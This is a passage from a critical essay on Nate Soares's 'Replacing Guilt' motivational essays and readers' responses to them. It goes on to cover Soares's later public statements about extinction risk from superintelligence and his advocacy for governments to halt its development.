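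A more serious problem is that the parent may well be right about the broccoli. The child rebels because they dislike the situation, and would rebel just as hard if eating the broccoli were good for them. Soares wants people to spare "no thought for whether you will struggle", and this makes sense for some wrongs. Nobody needs to reconsider every morning whether malaria is bad, and doing so would leave less energy for fighting it.

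For other problems, the main question is whether to fight. Doctors might offer a patient with advanced cancer another round of treatment that would probably add very few months and make the remaining ones much worse. A reflex to defy death would push the patient towards accepting. Soares might say that the patient can also fight by refusing treatment and making the remaining months as good as possible. But if both choices count as defiance, the reflex doesn't help the patient choose.

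Some of Soares's advice elsewhere in the series would help here, including his advice on choosing "bad" over "worse". "Obvious advice", in Akash's summary, also includes asking yourself whether your plan is actually terrible. Defiance is much safer in someone who already has these habits. Soares calls defiance a keystone of his own motivation, but says he doesn't know how to teach it.

### Neo on the rooftop

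Soares uses Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, to show the difference between defying a person and defying the world. In the film, Neo discovers that he lives in a simulation and can bend its rules. In Soares's version, Neo is trapped inside the simulation twenty years later. His connections to the outside world have all died or disappeared, and he has lost his powers. He stands on top of a skyscraper, looking across at its twin, and cannot quite remember what flying was like. Someone comes out onto the roof and shouts at him to get back.

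If Neo defied the person shouting at him, he might do something rash to show them up. Soares would have him defy the world instead. When Neo hears the shout, he remembers that he is in the matrix and that its rules have no power over him, and he leaps.

The example makes the distinction clear, but it works only because Soares has told the reader that Neo is right. Neo has memories that nobody around him can confirm and powers that have stopped working. A man who had imagined the whole story could have the same memories, lack of powers and sudden feeling of clarity, so Neo can't tell from that feeling whether it is insight or delusion. In "Confidence all the way up", Soares counted on friends and failsafes to make him notice his errors. The stranger on the roof could do that for Neo, but Neo treats the warning as encouragement.

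Neo could step back from the edge and see whether he can float an inch above the roof, which would take a minute and wouldn't kill him if he failed. People can test many ordinary constraints just as easily and safely. Someone who assumes that a famous scientist would never answer their letter can send one and find out. Soares's advice to shake off illusory constraints is good when a person can recover from being wrong about which ones are illusory, but not when the test is stepping off a skyscraper.

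### How we will be measured

The last post before Soares's short conclusion is about what all this effort is for. "You will be measured only by what actually happens," he writes. Nature, he says, won't judge people by how often they worked as hard as they could, whether they were good or bad inside, or how well they can explain what went wrong. He adds that people use different measuring sticks: some want a happy life for themselves, some want their children never to have to debase themselves to survive, and others want a distant future full of flourishing civilizations. He thinks they are all trying to make the actual history of the universe go as well as possible.

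He finds this helps with two opposite kinds of guilt. People who feel vaguely restless because they think nothing matters can ask how they would like that history to go. People who berate themselves for every imperfection can look at their situation afresh and choose what to do next.

It also limits the dubious virtues. In "Defiance", Soares told readers to see the current state of affairs as their adversary. Here he warns that people easily confuse retaliating, overcoming adversity and growing stronger with their actual goals. A reckless person also has to count the damage they caused, because it is part of the outcome.

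The standard is a harsh way to judge people, though, because results depend partly on luck. If twenty people each followed Path A perfectly, on average nineteen of them would have nothing to show for it. Soares was more generous in "Have no excuses", where the person who lost the good bet could say that they would make it again given what they knew. In his conclusion to the series, he tells readers to take whichever action "seems most likely to lead to a future full of light", and what seems likely also depends on what they know at the time. People can care about results above everything else and still judge a past decision by the information available at the time. Soares blurs this distinction when he says that "you" will be measured by results, and someone whose careful work failed could take that as a new reason to feel worthless.

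Soares later shortened the post for a winter solstice speech in the San Francisco Bay Area, and *How We Will Be Measured (abridged)* (2019) is gentler on this point. He concedes that his observation "carries little content" but says he finds it freeing. He may only be able to improve things in small and personal ways, and people will suffer and die tomorrow whatever he does. That hurts, but he doesn't need to feel guilty about it, because guilt doesn't help make the future better.

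In the original post, Soares called shaping the future each person's "personal task", even with friends and allies to help. In the speech, he describes it as a game of "everyone versus the environment", in which people go wrong when they start playing against each other. This view is easier on someone whose own project fails, since they are on the same side as whoever succeeds.

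## What readers and Soares made of the stance, 2020 to 2026

### When desperation backfires

Some people trying to do good have worked less well because they were desperate. Ross (2020), in *Desperation Hamster Wheels*, describes her first few jobs, when she badly wanted to have an impact and feared that she couldn't. One Saturday she sat in a coffee shop reading a book about biosafety, the safe handling of dangerous organisms, because she thought it might lead to a useful career. The book interested her, but she was so worn out that she had to force herself through each page. She thought she would be a failure if she didn't do this excellently.

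Ross names three causes. She measured her worth by her impact, she constantly felt too unskilled to have the impact she wanted, and she thought in black and white, seeing herself as either good enough or not. As a result, she looked for ways to help only through the organization that already employed her, and considered only the roles her community praised most. She also kept attempting research before she had learned how to do it. Each mistake felt like a verdict on whether she could ever be useful, and the negative feedback made her more desperate.

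Ross's essay doesn't mention Soares, so it is relevant to his claims but isn't a response to them. His best reply would be that she was working to avoid feeling like a failure, which is close to his description of guilt, while "Desperation" is about wanting a goal. That reply is partly fair, but Ross also cared about the goal. Any kind of desperation may also narrow a person's search. "Recklessness" tells people to work as hard as they can on the best path they see until a better one appears. Ross's better path was a different job, and she found it easier to look for one openly once she was calmer.

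Ross is unsure what helped, but her guesses include medication for anxiety and depression, a role that suited her strengths, a partner who doesn't care how much impact she has, and time spent grieving that she wasn't as clever as she had hoped. Then her mother died, and Ross saw that her mother's lifelong insecurities had not mattered in the end. Later a concussion kept her from working for a couple of months, and she found that her life still seemed valuable to her. Too much changed for anyone to tell which of these helped, but the grieving, at least, resembles what Soares recommends in "Come to your terms".

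Ross adds in the comments that she finds it stressful to assess her impact more than a couple of times a year, but has no trouble ranking her tasks by expected value every day. Unlike the assessment, the ranking is about her tasks rather than about her. Soares's soccer player, who gets exercise while thinking about the game, has a similar advantage.

One commenter, Ozzie Gooen, doubted that people need to believe their lives have value apart from their impact. He tries to think of his own life only as a means to an end, and says this is possible without feeling guilty. Ross agreed that her belief isn't essential for everyone, but still thought she could do the most good by paying more attention to her own happiness than she used to.

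### Calm uncertainty and anxious hedging

"Confidence all the way up" describes someone who can list their doubts without sounding worried. This leaves open a problem that Chi (2021) raised in *Chi's Quick takes*. Effective altruists want people to say how sure they are, but Chi suspected that much of their hedging was really anxiety. When a book asked readers to guess whether a very hesitant speaker was a man or a woman, Chi, who was trying to use fewer qualifiers, immediately thought the speaker was an effective altruist. Chi also suspected that the hedging encouraged people to think they needed permission to work on important problems.

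Misha Yagudin replied that the two feel quite different, and cited the conversation at the start of Soares's essay. He wrote that people can be relaxed about being uncertain, and that admitting uncertainty makes it easier to say later that they were wrong. Chi accepted the difference but thought the two can look the same from outside. Anxious people can even mistake their own hedging for honesty about uncertainty, especially if they see others win respect for similar phrases.

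Chi then distinguished several uses of qualifiers. "I'm 70% confident in this belief" can mean that the speaker sees a 70% chance of still holding it after a lot of reflection. "I think this event is 70% likely" describes the event, and the speaker may be very sure or very unsure of that number. People also hedge to make a discussion friendlier, to avoid looking silly, or to tell a group not to spend long on their point. Chi found it hard to tell friendliness from fear without knowing the speaker's intention. Chi had said "I could be wrong" that same day, suspected it was anxiety, and then decided it had been an honest report.

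Yagudin thought people could confuse the two on a forum but not in person, where everyone gives clues about how they feel. Soares's experience suggests these clues can mislead, since his friend heard confidence even as Soares listed his doubts. Another effective altruist has described facing the same difficulty as a speaker, when trying to stop colleagues from deferring too much without running into the "confidence all the way up" issue.

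Yagudin's remedy was to encourage bets, numerical estimates and public admissions that an argument had changed someone's mind. Chi liked these but found them frightening, and worried that confident people would take them up while others stayed silent. Yagudin also warned that a number is unsatisfactory without a track record or some reasoning behind it. Both points suggest an easier first step, which is to check whether a qualifier is informative. "I've read one study on this" helps the listener decide how much weight to give a claim, even if a nervous person says it, whereas "I might be wrong" is true of nearly every claim.

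### Determination instead

*The virtue of determination*, the last in a sequence of essays, answers Soares directly. Its writer says that his three virtues of desperation, recklessness and defiance don't "hook neatly" into their motivation, but doesn't argue that they are harmful or mistaken. The writer offers determination instead, and describes three facets of it that they do find moving.

One facet is a determination "not to be a dumbass". The writer pictures trillions of future people looking back at the twenty-first century, when everything depended on some ten billion humans who barely noticed. They wouldn't blame the writer for falling short. They would see a child, but the writer would rather resemble a ten-year-old who can make plans than a five-year-old who can't. The writer compares flinching from a task you have chosen to using one hand to slap down the other.

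Another is a "grinding inevitability", by which the writer means a pressure that comes from you and acts on the world, rather than an obligation that presses on you. The third is camaraderie with past scientists and campaigners, and with friends who are trying now. The writer thinks camaraderie can't carry anyone all the way to exceptional work, because at some point they have to look hard at their comrades' failures.

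The imagined audience is a risky motive for anyone prone to guilt. A reader could easily forget that the future people are forgiving and remember only that they are watching. The quotations behind the second facet also give different advice. Bruce Lee says to exceed your level even if it kills you, while Churchill says never to give in "except to convictions of honour and good sense". Churchill's exception makes his advice a better guide, and defiance as Soares describes it could use a similar exception.

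Camaraderie adds the most to the series, because a person can feel desperation, recklessness and defiance alone. Soares has despaired at feeling friendless. His later solstice speech, about everyone playing on the same side, comes closer to the camaraderie the essay describes. He could also reply that he never required anyone to have his three virtues, since he left open what would drive his readers.

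Other readers have found "Desperation" useful as it stands. In a discussion of whether effective altruists should try to maximize the good they do, one commenter cited the essay in defense of going all out. This person thought some people would do well to maximize more, if they really wanted to, while allowing for burnout, appearances and uncertainty. The commenter would maximize only at work, and said of their love of climbing that they would be lying to themselves if they called it a means to greater impact.

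This is a sensible way to use Soares's permission, and it fits his advice to keep effort sustainable. But a plan to maximize while allowing for everything that gives you pause is hard to distinguish from a plan to act sensibly. The commenter seems to take from Soares mostly the reassurance that it is all right to want something very much.

### Fighting at very long odds

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". A commenter explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's endorsement, that the title and one of the answers were April Fool's jokes, but the pessimism was serious. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, sums up the post in three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because nobody has a workable plan for AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend); the right response is to maximize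 the log odds of survival; and the way to do that is to adopt the mindset of dying with dignity.

The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and on a log scale every doubling of the odds counts equally. Moving from 1:999 to 2:999 counts as much as moving from 1:1 to 2:1, though the first adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival and the second adds almost 17 points. If two plans each have a known chance of success, the one with the higher chance also has the higher log odds. The log scale matters for morale because it makes a small improvement look like progress.

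Ladish grants the first two claims for the sake of argument and rejects the third. The phrase sounds depressing to him, so he doubts it would help him do his best. His alternative is "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games. An out is a card that could still win a losing hand, and playing to your outs means playing as though it will come. His objection doesn't rebut Soares, who would probably be comfortable with either phrase. Soares had already told people in "Recklessness" not to let the odds determine how hard they try, and people who can follow that advice don't need a flattering scale. For those who can't, the law of equal and opposite advice suggests using whichever picture keeps them working.

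A greater danger is that people who think they have almost nothing to lose will do things they would otherwise refuse. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post argued that outcomes count, not effort, which is very close to Soares's own standard in "How we will be measured". The commenter concluded that people should break ethical rules if doing so improved the chance of success by even 1 in 100,000. Someone else replied that most people can't judge such tiny effects and often get even the direction wrong. Yudkowsky objected that under the commenter's plan, someone does the bad thing and then almost certainly everybody dies anyway. He thought such people also damage whatever chances remain, because they assume that giving up their ethics must help.

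A small calculation supports him. Suppose someone believes that a fraud would raise the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that people discover the fraud and lose trust in everyone working on the problem, which would lower the chance of survival by 1 in 500. The expected loss is then 1 in 50,000, twice the expected gain, and few people contemplating fraud could rule out a 1% risk of discovery. Soares's standard already counts such harm, but it doesn't tell a desperate person how to estimate it, and a firm rule against fraud protects people who would estimate it badly.

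Another reader, replying to advice on staying motivated when success seems unlikely, admired the heroes of older tragedies, who get up again and lose anyway. This reader would keep fighting even when it seemed irrational. Soares wouldn't go that far, because he wants people to change paths when they find a better one. The reader also argued, more practically, that people can talk themselves into despair, and that a commitment made in advance keeps them working until they get new information or find a new strategy. That is a good reason to continue when doing so requires little sacrifice, but a weaker one when each extra year means giving up a great deal.

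### Speaking without shame

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) applies his views on confidence to politics, urging people to say plainly what they believe about the danger. He thinks listeners take a worry less seriously if the speaker seems embarrassed by it. He wrote this shortly before he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like today's methods.

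His evidence was the early response to the book. He thinks they approached seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. He also says that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and that many celebrities never replied. The praise shows that blunt claims don't repel everyone, but nobody sent a cautious version of the book to a similar group, so we can't tell from these responses whether blunt claims work better than cautious ones.

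Soares advised friends who were drafting SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, to be more explicit about extinction. They did not take the advice, and the governor vetoed the bill. One friend concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid for politicians to see what it was for. "Have no excuses" tells people to learn from every failure, but Soares admits that this one taught very little, because the veto fit both views.

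A commenter recommended Soares's advice on being confident in confusing situations, but thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience. The commenter's concern was that listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and may not feel free to ask why anyone should believe the claim. Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what listeners already think, and said he wasn't asking anyone to pretend. He objected to people who believe the danger is grave but answer hesitantly because their friends disagree about whether its probability is 25% or 90%.

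Another commenter noticed that Soares's examples of good phrasing mostly begin with "I", as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it", while his bad examples press the listener to agree. Speaking in the first person may be the best way to reconcile courage with honesty, because a speaker can state a belief firmly as their own and the listener can then ask what supports it.

Some people go further and think that ambitious work requires overconfidence. In an online argument about this, one writer modeled a project whose allies work harder when its leader seems more confident. In such a model, the leader gets the best result by showing more confidence than their honest estimate supports. A critic replied that allies may trust a leader less if the confidence is unwarranted, and that the model supports signaling confidence but not holding an inaccurate private estimate. Deliberately signaling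 more confidence than you have would also be the kind of pretending that Soares rejects.

A third participant cited an old post by Soares and guessed that "part of you" must believe in outsized success to have a chance of it. Their example was Norman Borlaug, the wheat scientist often credited with saving huge numbers of people from famine. They doubted that he had been well calibrated about his career as a whole, but conceded that many unsuccessful founders and researchers are just as confident. "Recklessness" doesn't support the guess, and Soares would presumably say that no part of Borlaug needed to be wrong about the odds. It is unclear whether most people can aim for outsized success without some part of them misjudging the odds, and the guess may be right about those who can't.

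### Soares on hope and despair

In September 2025 Jon Bateman, who hosts a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, asked Soares what it was like to believe that everyone might die. Soares said that he didn't let himself lose too much sleep over it. He had mourned when he first realized the danger, which he thought was on Thanksgiving Day in 2012. That was more than two years before he began *Replacing Guilt*, so when he told readers to look at the dark world and come to terms with losing, he was probably describing something he had already done.

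Soares told Bateman that he was "in a sense" an optimist, because he thinks people can learn to live with dangerous technology. He also said he had no hope in current work on alignment, since a first mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. He hoped instead that governments would agree to stop, as they did when they banned the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

In Raskin's *Interview with Nate Soares*, Soares said there was "plenty of hope that we live", and also that he expected to die from AI. The statements are compatible because the book's title is conditional. To use made-up numbers, if there is a 70% chance that someone builds superintelligence and a 95% chance that it then kills everyone, the overall chance of death is about 67%. Someone with those beliefs would expect to die but could still hope, and work, to lower the 70%.

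Raskin also asked when Soares would admit he was wrong. Soares answered that if a superintelligence ran for a week without killing everyone, it would violate his best model, and if it ran for five years, he would say he had been wrong. "My neck is all the way out, and I hope it gets chopped off," he said. This is a clear commitment, but it can't serve as one of the failsafes he counts on to catch his errors, because the test would come only after somebody had built a superintelligence, which he wants to prevent.

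In December 2025 Nate Hagens asked Soares where his confidence came from. His answer, in The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), begins with a joke about a man who buys a lottery ticket and puts his chances at 50-50, since he will either win or lose. Someone who has no idea which number will come up should be nearly certain of losing. Soares thinks superintelligence could turn out in a vast number of ways and that very few are good for people, so his uncertainty about which one would happen makes him confident that it would be bad. Lottery players can't influence the draw, but developers are at least trying to steer their systems, so the argument depends on how well they can do it. Soares replies that companies grow these systems by automatically adjusting huge numbers of parameters, and have no way to put a chosen goal deep inside them.

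In the same conversation he recommended caution only where one mistake would kill everyone, a limit that "Recklessness" had left unclear. He described himself as generally optimistic about new technology, because people who make mistakes leave notes that help others do better. The essay's advice to fix what you break therefore doesn't cover mistakes that would kill everyone, though individuals have reason to be cautious about much smaller harms.

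He also said that people who want to help should now consider policy over technical work, and that this pained him because he prefers the technical side. This is an example of the readiness to change paths that he had asked of his founders. His personal advice to listeners was gentler than the titles of his dubious virtues suggest. He had seen many people work themselves into distress over the future, and he didn't think it helped. He told them to do what they could, push back when anyone called disaster inevitable, and then live a good life.

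His calm is some evidence that a person can hold these beliefs for more than a decade without breaking down, but it is weak evidence for his methods, because he may have been calm to begin with. When Raskin asked whether hard times tempted him to believe in the supernatural, he said he had never felt the appeal of madness and couldn't see what others found in it. Readers who feel such temptations may need help that his essays don't offer.

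By October 2026 Soares thought it more than 50% likely that humanity had less than a decade left. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reports that he still does everything he can to prevent this and doesn't think it inevitable. Soares referred to a 1948 essay in which C. S. Lewis hoped that if the atomic bomb came, people would be doing ordinary things such as playing tennis. Soares would rather they were lobbying their governments for nonproliferation treaties. He also still welcomed being wrong. When Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was about to resign over the danger, Soares advised him to consider organizing his coworkers instead. Coxon quit and drew wide attention to the issue, and Soares said he was "super glad" that Coxon had ignored him.

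Soares stopped paying into his 401(k), an American retirement account, about ten years ago, around the time he was finishing the series. This is a poor model for other people, who can commit fully to preventing a disaster and still prepare for the possibility that it never comes. Someone who shares his estimate might still have nearly a one in two chance of being alive in ten years, and would then need something to live on.
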